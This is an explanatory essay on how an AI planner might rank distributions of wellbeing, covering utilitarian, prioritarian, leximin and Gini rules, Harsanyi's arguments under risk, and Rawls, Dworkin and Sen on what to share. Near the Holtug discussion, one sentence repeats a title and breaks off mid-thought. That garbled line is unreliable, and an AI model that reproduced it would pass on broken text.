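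Maximin compares only the lowest levels, so it picks R. It also gives P the same score as the disaster that leaves everyone at 10, which violates the Pareto principle. Leximin avoids this by comparing the second-lowest levels when the lowest are equal, then the third-lowest, and so on. It also picks R, but ranks P above the disaster because Beth is at 40 instead of 10. The isoelastic rule approaches leximin as γ rises. *Fair Influence Maximization* (2020), on spreading information fairly through a social network, proves that the two select the same option above some finite value of the parameter. For our three policies, that value is about 6.6.

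The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a precise version of the sufficientarian threshold rule. The rule counts each person's wellbeing only up to the threshold, applies a concave function such as the square root, and adds up the results. If two outcomes tie, it compares their total wellbeing, counting anyone below the threshold as exactly at it. At a threshold of 20, Q and R tie, and the rule picks Q because its total is higher. At a threshold of 30, it picks R. The simpler version described earlier picks the same outcomes.

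With square roots, raising the threshold past about 33 switches the rule from R back to Q, because it then counts more of what Beth and Carl would lose under R. A variant of the rule also gives priority to the worse off above the threshold. With square roots and a threshold of 10, the variant picks Q, while the sufficientarian rule picks P.

Chen and Hooker also describe a formula that combines maximin with the utilitarian sum:

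W = (n − 1)Δ + the sum over everyone of max(wᵢ − Δ, w₍₁₎).

This formula counts anyone within a distance Δ of the worst-off person at that person's level, and everyone else at their own level minus Δ. P scores highest when Δ is below 30, and R scores highest when it is above 30. At exactly 30, all three policies score 150. A developer might choose this formula as a compromise between the total and the minimum, but no value of Δ makes Q score higher than both P and R.

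| Rule | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: total | 150 | 135 | 90 | P |
| Prioritarian: sum of square roots | 19.49 | 19.69 | 16.43 | Q |
| Nash welfare: product, baseline 0 | 40,000 | 70,000 | 27,000 | Q |
| Generalised Gini: weights 3, 2, 1 | 210 | 225 | 180 | Q |
| Maximin and leximin: lowest level | 10 | 25 | 30 | R |
| Threshold 20: square roots up to the threshold | 12.11 | 13.42 | 13.42 | Q, on the total |
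| Threshold 30: square roots up to the threshold | 14.12 | 15.95 | 16.43 | R |

### Three axioms

Several rules pick Q, so we can't tell from this one choice which of them is best. Economists and philosophers also compare rules by axioms, which are general conditions that a good ranking might have to meet.

The Pigou-Dalton principle holds that moving a fixed amount of wellbeing from a better-off to a worse-off person is an improvement if it shrinks the gap between them and affects nobody else. For example, if four people have wellbeing of 10, 2, 25 and 5, moving 3 units from the first to the second gives 7, 5, 25 and 5, which is better under the principle. The utilitarian rule ranks the two distributions equally, because the total is 42 either way. Such a transfer also makes no difference under the threshold rule when both people are above the threshold, or under maximin when neither is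 the worst off. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) therefore describes the utilitarian and maximin rules as favouring redistribution only weakly, since they never count an equalising transfer as a loss but don't always count it as a gain.

Separability again means that unaffected people make no difference to the ranking. Continuity means that if one outcome is better than another, it stays better when people's levels change by a small enough amount. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, shows how leximin violates continuity. Leximin ranks two people at 1 and 3 above two people at 1 and 2. But if the person at 1 in the first pair falls to 0.999, leximin ranks that pair below the second, and the same would happen with any smaller loss.

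| Rule | Pigou-Dalton | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prioritarian, including Nash welfare with one baseline for everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generalised Gini | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximin | No | No | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | No |
| Threshold, no priority above it | No | Yes | No |
| Threshold, with priority above it | Yes | Yes | No |

Of all welfarist rankings, not just those in the table, only prioritarian ones meet all three axioms. A ranking is welfarist if it depends only on people's wellbeing, obeys the Pareto principle and is impartial between people (so Amir and Carl could swap places without making the outcome better or worse).

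*Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018), which applies these ideas to automated decisions, reports that a continuous ranking that ignores unaffected people and treats everyone alike must apply the same function g to each person's level and add up the results. The Pareto principle requires g to increase with a person's level, and Pigou-Dalton requires it to rise more slowly at higher levels.

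This is a strong argument for prioritarianism if all three axioms are right. Utilitarians reject Pigou-Dalton, though their rule satisfies separability and continuity. People who want to favour the worse off may still question either of those two.

### Should unaffected people matter?

The Stanford Encyclopedia turns Parfit's Egyptology argument against the generalised Gini rule with an example about three people. Able and Baker live near each other, and Rick lives far away, perhaps on another planet. Moving from option A to option B would raise Able from 50 to 54 and lower Baker from 100 to 90. It would make no difference to Rick. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, the scores are as follows:

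| Option | Rick | Able | Baker | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 50 | 100 | 390 |
| B | 70 | 54 | 90 | 392 |
| A | 10 | 50 | 100 | 230 |
| B | 10 | 54 | 90 | 228 |

When Rick is at 70, Able is the worst off and has a weight of 3. Able's gain then adds 12 to the score, Baker's loss subtracts 10, and B scores higher. When Rick is at 10, Able's weight drops to 2, the gain adds only 8, and A scores higher. A planner that uses this rule has to find out how Rick is doing to choose between the options, even though neither option affects him. The sum of square roots ranks A higher in both cases.

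A supporter of rank weights can reply that Rick doesn't affect which option is better for Able and Baker as a pair, but may affect which is better for all three, because he is one of the three and his level determines whether Able is at the bottom. This reply is consistent, but it makes the planner's choice depend on whom its designers include in the group. If they count only Able and Baker, with weights of 2 and 1, A wins by 200 to 198, but if they include Rick at 70, B wins.

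The dispute matters less in very large populations. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that various egalitarian rules converge with prioritarian ones when enough people are unaffected by the choice. This would happen with rank weights because, if Able and Baker are two people among billions, their ranks depend almost entirely on how their levels compare with a fixed background, so each level has a nearly fixed weight. For a planner that counts only the few hundred users of one service, the background is small and the two kinds of rule can still differ.

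### A pill for a headache

The more telling objection to leximin and threshold rules concerns what they do in practice, since few people have strong feelings about a technical condition like continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Darsh, who has the same serious chronic illness as everyone else in a certain group but also gets tension headaches, which make him slightly worse off than the others. A pill can either stop his headaches from getting slightly worse or cure everyone else in the group of the illness. Leximin gives the pill to Darsh, however many others are in the group.

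Suppose Darsh is at 20 and would fall to 19.9 without the pill, while each of the others is at 20.5 and would rise to 60 if cured. An isoelastic rule with γ at 6.6 gives so much priority to the worse off that R is about as good as Q. Yet under the same rule, curing one person is still about 30 times as important as relieving Darsh's headaches. A rule with a high priority parameter can therefore agree with leximin about our three policies but disagree with it about the pill.

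Threshold rules have a similar problem near the threshold. But a rule can violate continuity without being this extreme. For example, a rule could rank outcomes by the sum of square roots and use a second concave function only to break ties. So the headache case is a good reason to reject leximin, but it doesn't show that every acceptable rule has to be continuous.

### Units and the zero point

The three axioms leave the choice of g open. Adler and Treich prefer the isoelastic function because its rankings don't change when we multiply everyone's wellbeing by the same number, as we would if we switched to a smaller unit. Other prioritarian functions, such as the exponential function g(w) = −e^(−kw) with k positive, lack this property. With k at 0.01, the exponential function ranks P narrowly above Q. If we double all the figures and keep k the same, it ranks Q above P.

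Nebel thinks this argument is mistaken because the formula should apply to quantities with units, such as 10 "utils", and not to bare numbers. We can then tell a change of unit from a real doubling of everyone's wellbeing. If the unit is halved, we have to halve k as well, and the ranking stays the same. But if everyone really becomes twice as well off, there is no obvious reason the ranking could not change.

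The isoelastic function has a more serious problem with lives whose wellbeing is below zero. It is undefined for them when γ is 0.5 or 1, because negative numbers have no real square root or logarithm. When γ is 3, it gives −0.5 for a person at −1 and −0.125 for a person at −2, so a planner could raise its score by making a miserable person more miserable.

Nebel proves that no other prioritarian function can solve this while keeping the same rankings when all levels are multiplied by the same positive number. The proof starts with four people at 0. By continuity, some loss L for one person exactly cancels out a gain of 1 for another, so (1, −L, 0, 0) is as good as (0, 0, 0, 0). If multiplying doesn't change the rankings, (2, −2L, 0, 0) is also as good as (0, 0, 0, 0). Spreading the gain over two people and the loss over the other two gives (1, −L, 1, −L). By Pigou-Dalton, this is better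 than (2, −2L, 0, 0), and therefore better than (0, 0, 0, 0). But it also just makes the original, neutral change twice, once for each pair, so by separability it is exactly as good as (0, 0, 0, 0), which is a contradiction.

A developer might respond by setting zero at the lowest level that anyone could reach under the available options. Nebel shows that irrelevant options can then change the decision. Suppose Ann and Bob are equally badly off, and we can either give each of them 1 unit or give Bob 3 and Ann nothing. The results are (1, 1) and (0, 3) when measured from the lowest available level, and the sum of square roots favours helping both. A third option that would make each of them 100 units worse off moves the zero point, even though nobody would choose it, so the first two results become (101, 101) and (100, 103). The rule then favours giving Bob 3 units and Ann nothing.

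The alternative is to set one zero point in advance, low enough that nobody will fall below it. Adler and Treich suggest the level of bare subsistence or lower, though they consider this debatable. The choice matters a great deal because the priority given to a person grows without limit as their level approaches zero. When γ is 1, raising someone from 0.1 to 1 is worth as much as raising someone else from 10 to 100.

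### The cost of inequality

A sum of square roots such as P's 19.49 means little by itself, but three people at 42.2 would have the same sum. Economists call this level the equally distributed equivalent. The general formula for the isoelastic rule is

E = (the average of w^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ)),

and when γ is 1, E is the nth root of the product of the n levels. Machine-learning researchers know this quantity as a power mean. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) derives it from the standard axioms of welfare economics together with two further conditions that fix its scale.

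| γ | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 30.0 |
| 0.5 | 42.2 | 43.1 | 30.0 |
| 1 | 34.2 | 41.2 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 37.8 | 30.0 |
| 10 | 11.3 | 28.2 | 30.0 |

As γ rises, the equivalent for P falls quickly from the average level, 50, towards Amir's level of 10. R has no inequality, so its equivalent is always 30.

The Atkinson index expresses the same information as a proportion:

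A = 1 − E / (average wellbeing).

For P, with γ at one half, the index is 1 − 42.2/50, or about 0.16. By this rule, it would be worth giving up as much as 16% of total wellbeing to make everyone equal. The index for Q is 0.04. With γ at 1, the index is 0.32 for P and 0.08 for Q.

Atkinson introduced the index in 1970 as a measure of income inequality. Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas a year earlier, but according to Aaberge (2017), Atkinson learned of them only after a journal accepted his article. *The effect of housewife labor on gdp calculations* (2023) repeats Atkinson's own explanation: an index of 0.30 means that 70% of the national income would achieve the same social welfare if everyone had an equal share. The more familiar Gini coefficient works the same way, as *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* points out, but it weights incomes by rank. For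 three people the weights are 5, 3 and 1, divided by 9. These give P an equivalent of 30, which is 40% below its average, so its Gini coefficient is 0.4.

The index needs careful handling when someone has nothing. *A Fair, Flexible, Zero-Waste Digital Electricity Market* (2025) uses it to measure how fairly a market shares its benefits, and when γ is 1 the paper's formula leaves out everyone at zero, presumably because zero has no logarithm. With that formula, lowering Amir from 10 to 0 under policy P would raise the equivalent from 34.2 to 63.2, because only Beth and Carl would still count.

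The index measures only inequality, so a planner told only to minimise it would prefer R to Q, and would be indifferent between R and the disaster that leaves everyone at 10, since the index is zero for both. *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020) avoids this problem in A/B tests, in which a company tries out two versions of a product on different users. It multiplies the total that the company wants to increase, such as the number of visits, by 1 − A. A version with 1,000 visits and an index of 0.2 then counts the same as one with 800 visits spread equally among the users.

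## Does reasoning about risk favour maximising the total?

The planner that chose between policies P, Q and R knew how each would turn out. In practice a planner usually knows only what is likely, and one of the best arguments for the utilitarian rule starts from choices made under this uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two people, Carlie and Dave. Under one policy, a coin toss decides whether Carlie ends up at 80 and Dave at 20, or the reverse. Each has an expected wellbeing of 50, which is the average of the levels they might reach, weighted by probability. Suppose the planner could instead guarantee them 46 each. The coin toss gives both a higher expected wellbeing, but it is certain to leave one of them at 20.

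### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that appears to favour the gamble. It builds on expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. If a person's ranking of lotteries is consistent in certain ways, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility.

The philosopher Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem's premises in terms of what is better and worse. The ranking of lotteries by how good they are for each person obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, and so does the ranking by how good they are overall. The remaining premise, ex ante Pareto, applies the Pareto principle before anyone knows how things will turn out. If a lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it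 is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall. It follows that the overall value of a lottery is

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b,

where U₁ is the first person's expected utility and so on, the weights a₁ to aₙ are positive, and b is a constant.

By ex ante Pareto, two lotteries that are equally good for each person are equally good overall, so the overall score can depend only on people's expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is halfway between what the two lotteries would give them, and the overall score must also be halfway between the two lotteries' scores. Other odds give the corresponding weighted averages. The formula for the overall score therefore has to be a weighted sum of expected utilities plus a constant, since a nonlinear formula would break this averaging. The weights are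 positive because whatever is better for one person and worse for nobody is better overall.

Assume for now that utility is the same thing as wellbeing, and that (80, 20) and (20, 80) are equally good distributions between Carlie and Dave because the planner is impartial. A coin toss between the two distributions is then exactly as good as either. It gives each person an expected utility of 50, so by ex ante Pareto it is also exactly as good as a guaranteed 50 each. Therefore (80, 20) is as good as (50, 50). The utilitarian rule also implies this, but under the Pigou-Dalton principle (50, 50) is better.

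So anyone who thinks (50, 50) is better has to reject a premise or deny that the theorem's utilities measure wellbeing. The theorem doesn't show that its premises are true or that everyone should have the same weight. If we multiply Carlie's utilities by ten and divide her weight by ten, W stays the same. Equal weights are therefore meaningless without a way to compare utilities between people, and Mongin and Pivato (2018) point out in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* that this has to come from outside the theorem.

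The theorem also needs everyone to agree on the probabilities. Mongin and Pivato imagine a policy that would give A 20 units and take 10 from B in one state of the world, and do the reverse in another. A thinks the first state has a probability of 0.6, and B thinks the second does. Each expects to gain 8, so both favour the policy, but only because each thinks they are more likely to win. If the loser lost 25 instead of 10, each would still expect to gain 2, although together they would be certain to lose 5. A utilitarian planner should then turn down a policy that everybody wants. This doesn't help with Carlie and Dave, who agree that the odds are even, but it shows that people can all support a policy beforehand for bad reasons.

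### Three ways to judge a gamble

A prioritarian can handle risk in at least three ways, which differ in when they take the average. The ex post rule applies the function g to everyone's level in each possible result, adds up, and then averages over the results. The ex ante rule first works out each person's expected wellbeing, and then applies g and adds up. The expected-equal-equivalent rule finds the equally distributed equivalent of each possible result, meaning the level that would be just as good if everyone had it, and averages those. With square roots, the rules give these scores:

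| Rule | Gamble | 46 each | Choice | Axioms it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post | 13.42 | 13.56 | 46 each | Ex ante Pareto |
| Ex ante | 14.14 | 13.56 | Gamble | State dominance, expected utility |
| Expected equal equivalent | 45 | 46 | 46 each | Ex ante Pareto, separability |
| Utilitarian | 100 | 92 | Gamble | Pigou-Dalton |

Under the ex post rule, the gamble is as good as a guaranteed 45 each, because √80 + √20 equals 2√45. The planner therefore picks a guaranteed 46 each, though the gamble would give each person 4 units more in expectation. An agent that learns to maximise expected reward follows this rule if its reward is the sum of the square roots of each person's amount.

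The ex ante rule respects what Carlie and Dave expect, but it violates state dominance, the principle that an option is better if it has the better result however things turn out. Whichever way the coin lands, one person will be at 80 and the other at 20. The planner chooses the gamble even though it knows that its own formula, the sum of square roots, ranks that result below the 46 each it turned down.

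The ex post rule has a different weakness, which appears when everyone shares the same fate. Suppose a coin toss will put both Carlie and Dave at 80 or both at 10, and the alternative is a guaranteed 40 each. None of these results is unequal, and the toss gives each person an expected value of 45. The ex post rule still ranks the guaranteed 40 higher, by 12.65 to 12.11. The expected-equal-equivalent rule ranks the toss higher, by 45 to 40. Pettigrew (2024), in *On justifying an account of moral goodness to each individual*, credits this rule to the economist Marc Fleurbaey. It ranks an option with a higher expected value for everyone below another only when people's fates may differ.

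But under this rule, a choice can depend on the levels of people it doesn't affect. Suppose only Carlie is at risk. She can have an even chance of 100 or 0, or a guaranteed 40, and Dave's level stays the same either way. If Dave is at 4, the expected equal equivalent is 18.5 for the gamble and 17.3 for the guarantee. If he is at 25, the figures are 31.3 and 32.1, so the planner switches to the guarantee. Under the ex ante and ex post rules, Dave's level would not affect the choice.

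These difficulties extend beyond prioritarianism. Carlie and Dave's gamble shows that every ranking that satisfies Pigou-Dalton, including leximin and the generalised Gini rule, must violate either state dominance or ex ante Pareto. The utilitarian rule satisfies both, along with expected utility and separability, which counts in its favour. But it must also treat (80, 20) as no worse than (50, 50).

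I think ex ante Pareto is easier to give up than state dominance.

A prioritarian might reply, with some reason, that Carlie and Dave both favour the gamble only because neither knows who will lose. The planner doesn't know either, but it knows that somebody will be at 20, and with full information it would prefer 46 each. Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve have argued against ex ante Pareto on these grounds. Their argument doesn't support the ex post rule's choice when fates are shared, since full information might then favour the toss. It also won't persuade a utilitarian, who would choose the unequal result even with full information.

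### A coin toss for an indivisible good

The economist Peter Diamond attacked a different premise, that the overall ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), he gave the example of a good worth 1 unit that can go to only one of two people. We can give it to the first person or toss a coin for it. If it makes no difference who ends up with the good, expected utility theory implies that tossing the coin is no better than giving it to the first person. Diamond objected that the toss is better because it gives the second person a fair chance.

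The ex post and expected-equal-equivalent rules are indifferent here too. Only the ex ante rule ranks the toss higher. If it adds the square roots of people's expected levels, the toss scores 1.41 because each person expects one half, while levels of 1 and 0 score 1.

Harsanyi replied that a "great lottery of life" had already given each person an equal chance of being the lucky one. But the same argument would defend a hospital that always gave kidneys to its director's friends. A better reply uses Mongin and Pivato's example of a mother who has one present for two children and would rather toss a coin than choose between them. If tossing is always better than simply giving the present to one child, she seems to have a reason to toss again once one child has won. She can answer that both children have now had their chance, but then she is judging options partly by their history, which none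 of the formulas includes.

Fair chances can also conflict with equal results. In an example from Adler and Sanchirico, one option leaves A at 3 and B at 1 for certain, while the other uses a coin toss to decide which of them ends up at 4 and which at 0. The total is 4 either way. If we sum square roots, the toss scores higher under the ex ante rule, by 2.83 to 2.73, because it equalises what A and B expect. The certain result scores higher under the ex post rule, by 2.73 to 2, because the toss leaves somebody with nothing. Adler and Sanchirico favour the ex post rule. A planner could follow it and still use a coin toss to break ties, which is all that Diamond's example strictly requires.

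### One patient or two

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) object in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* that prioritarians overlook the difference between one life and several. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of their case, Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, each equally likely, and must choose a treatment before she knows which.

| Treatment | Wellbeing if severe | Wellbeing if slight | Expected wellbeing | Average square root |
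|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.323 |
| For the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2.288 |

The treatment for the slight impairment gives Anandi higher expected wellbeing, and nobody else is affected. Yet the ex post rule requires the treatment for the severe impairment. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think a planner acting only for Anandi should maximise her expected wellbeing.

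Suppose that Bernard is certain to develop the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one. The planner can raise Bernard from 2 to 4 or Chimwala from 7 to 10. These are the same numbers as in Anandi's case, and under the ex post rule the planner should help Bernard. Otsuka and Voorhoeve accept that his being worse off is a reason to help him, but they think such a reason should count only when different people have competing claims. In Anandi's case, the same person would bear the loss in one possible future and receive the gain in another.

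The ex ante rule avoids the first part of the objection, because it always follows Anandi's expected wellbeing when nobody else is affected. The expected-equal-equivalent rule also follows it if she is the only person the planner counts. But if the planner also counts one bystander with a wellbeing of 100, the rule switches to the treatment for the severe impairment.

Supporters of the ex post rule have several replies. Some restrict it to conflicts between people, so that it doesn't apply to Anandi at all. Parfit proposed a hybrid that gives weight to both ex ante and ex post priority. Holtug defends the original verdict with a child, Friedrich, who may have a bad future or a good one and would get the same benefit in either. It seems more urgent, Holtug suggests, that Friedrich should have the benefit in the bad future. *In Defence of the Priority View* argues that *In Defence of the Priority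 View*

 one can say that giving priority is itself a plausible response to the fact that people lead separate lives. It may ignore the unity of a single life, but that is not an obvious fault in a view about how to share things between people.

Restricting the rule to conflicts is difficult because it can be unclear whether a case involves one. If a thousand people each face Anandi's odds independently, each expects to do better with the treatment for the slight impairment, so there is no conflict beforehand. Afterwards, about half of them will be at 2 when they could have been at 4. A planner that counts this as a conflict will again act against everyone's expected wellbeing, and one that doesn't is following the ex ante rule again.

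Prioritarians can say that Bernard and Chimwala have competing claims, and that Bernard's is stronger because he would benefit at a lower level of well-being. This explains why the planner should help him, but Otsuka and Voorhoeve can still ask why the same numbers should determine what to do in Anandi's case, where nobody competes with her.

### Choosing from behind a veil

Harsanyi had another argument for the utilitarian rule, which he first sketched in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953). If a poor person recommends redistribution, we can't tell whether they are being impartial or looking after themselves. Harsanyi therefore imagines an observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in society. If the observer maximises expected wellbeing, they will rank outcomes by average wellbeing. Someone with an equal chance of being Amir, Beth or Carl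 expects the most wellbeing under policy P, and so chooses it.

John Rawls drew a very different conclusion from a similar device, the veil of ignorance, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing principles for their society's basic institutions without knowing their own place in it, their talents or their aims in life. He thought they should choose by maximin rather than treat their ignorance as an equal chance of being anybody. He considered maximin reasonable when people cannot estimate the probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and could hardly accept the worst results of the other options.

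These conditions may fit a choice among institutions that could include slavery or religious persecution, but they don't fit the choice between Q and R. By assumption, a rise from 30 to 70 is a large benefit, so an observer has good reason to care about it. Nothing suggests that life at 25 is intolerable while life at 30 is acceptable. Also, Rawls used maximin as a rule for sharing social goods such as income and opportunity, not wellbeing itself.

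Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, takes a position between Harsanyi and Rawls. She keeps the equal chances but replaces expected utility with risk-weighted expected utility, which lets a cautious person give less weight to benefits that they might not get. A risk function r turns the probability p of getting at least a certain benefit into a weight. With r(p) = p², policy P guarantees the observer 10, which counts in full. It offers a two-thirds chance of 30 more, which has a weight of 4/9, and a one-third chance of another 60, which has a weight of 1/9:

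10 + (4/9 × 30) + (1/9 × 60) = 30.

Q scores 35 and R scores 30, so the observer chooses Q. The calculation is equivalent to using the rank weights behind the Gini coefficient. In general, a cautious observer of this kind ranks outcomes by a generalised Gini rule.

Buchak argues that an observer behind the veil should be cautious, since they are choosing for people who may not want to take risks. But the conclusion depends heavily on how cautious the observer is. If r(p) = p, the observer is a utilitarian, and if uncertain benefits have no weight, the observer follows maximin. The veil removes self-interest but doesn't determine how cautious to be, and experimenters who put volunteers behind a veil have to allow for the volunteers' attitudes to risk. Buchak's rule also has the problem with Rick, the distant bystander whose level could reverse the choice between helping Able and sparing Baker.

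One can also reject the veil altogether. An observer who accepts a chance of being Amir in return for a chance of being Carl is making a trade within one life, but under policy P, Amir gets nothing in return for Carl's good fortune.

### What is a gamble worth to the person who takes it?

Both of Harsanyi's arguments lead to the utilitarian rule only if a gamble is exactly as good for the person facing it as its expected wellbeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this assumption Bernoulli. It implies that an even chance of gaining or losing 10 units of wellbeing is neither good nor bad for someone, but perhaps the possible loss matters more than the possible gain.

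Suppose the value of a gamble to a person depends on the average square root of their wellbeing. Carlie and Dave's original gamble is then worth only as much to each of them as a guaranteed 45, so 46 each is better for both. The ex post rule with square roots now satisfies ex ante Pareto and all the other axioms for gambles. The utilitarian rule now violates ex ante Pareto, because it chooses a gamble that is worse for everyone. Harsanyi's theorem still holds, but the utilities to be added up are now square roots of wellbeing, so it supports prioritarianism. The veil argument changes in the same way. But the conflict with ex ante Pareto returns if the curve that describes people's caution differs from the one in the planner's formula.

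Sen had made a related objection to Harsanyi. Someone who prefers a certain $500 to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing must have a utility function in which the first $500 adds more than the second. Their choices alone don't tell us whether this is because the second $500 would benefit them less or because they dislike risk. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that before decision theory the word "wellbeing" did not refer to one exact scale, so Harsanyi was free to make it precise using choices under risk. If so, he did not confuse utility with some other quantity that utilitarians had meant.

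The philosopher John Broome has doubted whether prioritarianism and utilitarianism are distinct. If a prioritarian adds up the square roots of wellbeing, we can call those square roots "wellbeing" and describe the same ranking as utilitarian. Prioritarians reply that the relative sizes of gains and losses differ between the two scales. When policy Q replaces P, Carl loses twice as much as Amir gains on the original scale, but on the square-root scale Amir gains 1.84 and Carl loses 1.63. A utilitarian who uses the new scale thinks Amir's gain is larger than Carl's loss, while a prioritarian thinks it is smaller but matters more.

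This reply succeeds if we can judge the size of benefits without relying on either gambles or the moral ranking we want to reach. We can often do this roughly, as when we compare curing a headache with curing a chronic illness, but it is much less clear that we can do it precisely enough to tell a mild prioritarian from a utilitarian who uses a slightly different scale.

A developer therefore has to know where a planner's wellbeing figures come from before choosing a formula. Suppose Carlie and Dave's choices show that each values the gamble between 80 and 20 the same as a guaranteed 45, and the developer records utilities that reflect this caution. Adding up the square roots of those utilities would count their caution twice. The planner would then prefer a guaranteed 43 each to the gamble, although both of them value the gamble at 45 and would rather take it.

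## What should be shared fairly, and among whom?

Every rule so far divides wellbeing among a fixed group of people. Some philosophers think wellbeing is the wrong thing to divide, and others deny that justice is mainly about who ends up with how much. The result also depends heavily on who is in the group.

### Champagne tastes and cheerful hardship

Suppose a planner measures wellbeing by satisfaction and follows leximin, the rule that puts the least satisfied first. Someone who needs champagne and caviar to feel as satisfied as others do with a sandwich and a beer will then get more money than those others. Critics often raise this objection, as Sen (1979) notes in *Equality of What?*. Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, points out that people with equal incomes will almost certainly differ in satisfaction, so anyone who wants equality has to say which kind. He rejected equal satisfaction,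 partly because it seems to require compensating people who deliberately cultivate expensive tastes. According to *Welfare Luck Egalitarianism and Expensive Tastes* (2015), several egalitarians have replied that we can care about equal welfare and still hold people responsible for tastes they chose. That reply doesn't cover people who acquired expensive tastes through their upbringing.

Satisfaction can also hide hardship. Sen imagines a disabled man who can't get around but is as happy as anyone else, perhaps because he has a jolly disposition or has learned to expect little. Extra money raises his satisfaction less than it raises other people's, so a utilitarian gives him less than an equal share. Under leximin he gets nothing extra, because measured by satisfaction he isn't badly off.

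These cases count against measuring wellbeing by satisfaction, and a different account of wellbeing can avoid them. Arneson (1999), for example, defines wellbeing as achieving what is objectively worthwhile in life. But then somebody has to decide what is worthwhile, and people disagree about that. Much of the appeal of the alternatives to wellbeing is that they compare people without ranking their ways of life.

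### Goods, resources and capabilities

Rawls compared people by their primary goods, which he presumed every rational person wants. These include rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. His theory guarantees everyone the same basic liberties, which no economic gain can justify giving up. It allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance of reaching the better positions, and only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. This last condition, the difference principle, amounts to maximin applied to primary goods. Someone with a taste for champagne gets nothing extra, because Rawls held people responsible for their own aims.

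But Sen's disabled man gets nothing extra either. Rawls worried that hard cases distract our moral judgement by arousing pity. Sen replies that the problem extends beyond hard cases, because people's needs vary with their health, climate, working conditions and body size. He sees a kind of fetishism in valuing goods themselves instead of what they do for people.

Dworkin proposed that people should have equal resources. He imagined shipwrecked people who auction everything on their island, each starting with the same number of clamshells to bid with. At the end, nobody would rather have someone else's purchases, since they could have made the same bids. Someone who loves champagne can buy it but will have less of everything else. People who later work harder or save more can keep what they gain. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) quotes Dworkin's view that shares should be "ambition-sensitive"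 but not "endowment-sensitive".

In Dworkin's imagined auction, someone born blind gets as many clamshells to bid with as everyone else but has fewer ways to earn a living. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017) explains his solution, a hypothetical insurance market. We ask how much insurance against blindness the average person would buy if nobody knew whether they were blind. The state then collects the premiums and pays the benefits. If one person in a hundred is blind and the average person would buy 50,000 dollars of cover, everyone pays 500 dollars.

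A later version of these course notes, Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2022), objects that nobody actually chose the insurance policy and that the average policy might not pay for everything a disabled person needs. In Williams and Otsuka's *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, Williams argues that insurance still has an advantage over prioritarianism because it at least suggests a figure for how much the better off owe, while prioritarians struggle to give one without demanding too much of them or relying on intuition.

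Sen would instead ask what people are able to do. The basic capabilities he lists include moving about, eating adequately, having clothes and shelter, and taking part in the life of the community. The disabled man has a claim to help because he can't move about, however cheerful he is. The main difficulty is combining capabilities into one index, since someone has to decide how much weight to give mobility compared with a social life. Sen accepts that the weights will depend on the society. A planner could use capabilities in any of the formulas, for example by maximising their sum or applying leximin to them.

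| What is shared | Data an AI planner would need | What Sen's disabled man gets |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Everyone's satisfaction on a common scale, and how much more money would add to it | Less than an equal share under the utilitarian rule, nothing extra under leximin |
| Primary goods | Income, wealth, rights and opportunities, with a weight for each | Nothing extra |
| Dworkin's resources | Possessions, disabilities and talents, and the insurance people would have bought | The average policy's payout |
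| Capabilities | What each person could do, given their health, surroundings and local customs, with a weight for each capability | Help with moving about |

Tax records and laws supply much of the data on primary goods, but little on self-respect. A planner applying Dworkin's theory has to predict how people would make choices that nobody has ever faced. Capabilities are hard to observe because people with different options can behave the same way, as when someone who is fasting eats as little as someone who has no food.

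### Luck and desert

The comparison of policies P, Q and R set aside how Amir, Beth and Carl got what they have. Luck egalitarians think justice should remove inequalities that come from bad luck but not those that come from people's own choices. Dworkin distinguished brute luck, such as being born blind, from option luck, such as losing a bet.

Arneson defends this concern with a case about a park rescue team that can help only one of three groups: schoolchildren caught in an unexpected blizzard, experienced climbers who knowingly took a dangerous route, and tourists who got drunk and ignored the rangers' warnings. The team would save the same number of lives whichever group it helped, and the park is about to close, so the choice won't affect how future visitors behave. Arneson thinks the children have the strongest claim. He therefore amends prioritarianism so that a benefit also matters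 more the less responsible the recipient is for being badly off.

In *What is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) suggests that conservatives could hardly have made egalitarians look worse than luck egalitarian theories do. Replying to critics, she objects that luck egalitarianism humiliates the people it is supposed to help. To qualify for support, low earners have to prove that they lack talent and are not just choosing to work less. If a smoker and someone who never exercised both need a new heart, she doesn't want officials to judge which of them lived more virtuously. She agrees that a rescue team should save children first, but mainly because we have special responsibilities towards them. With enough rescuers, she would save everyone and fine the reckless.

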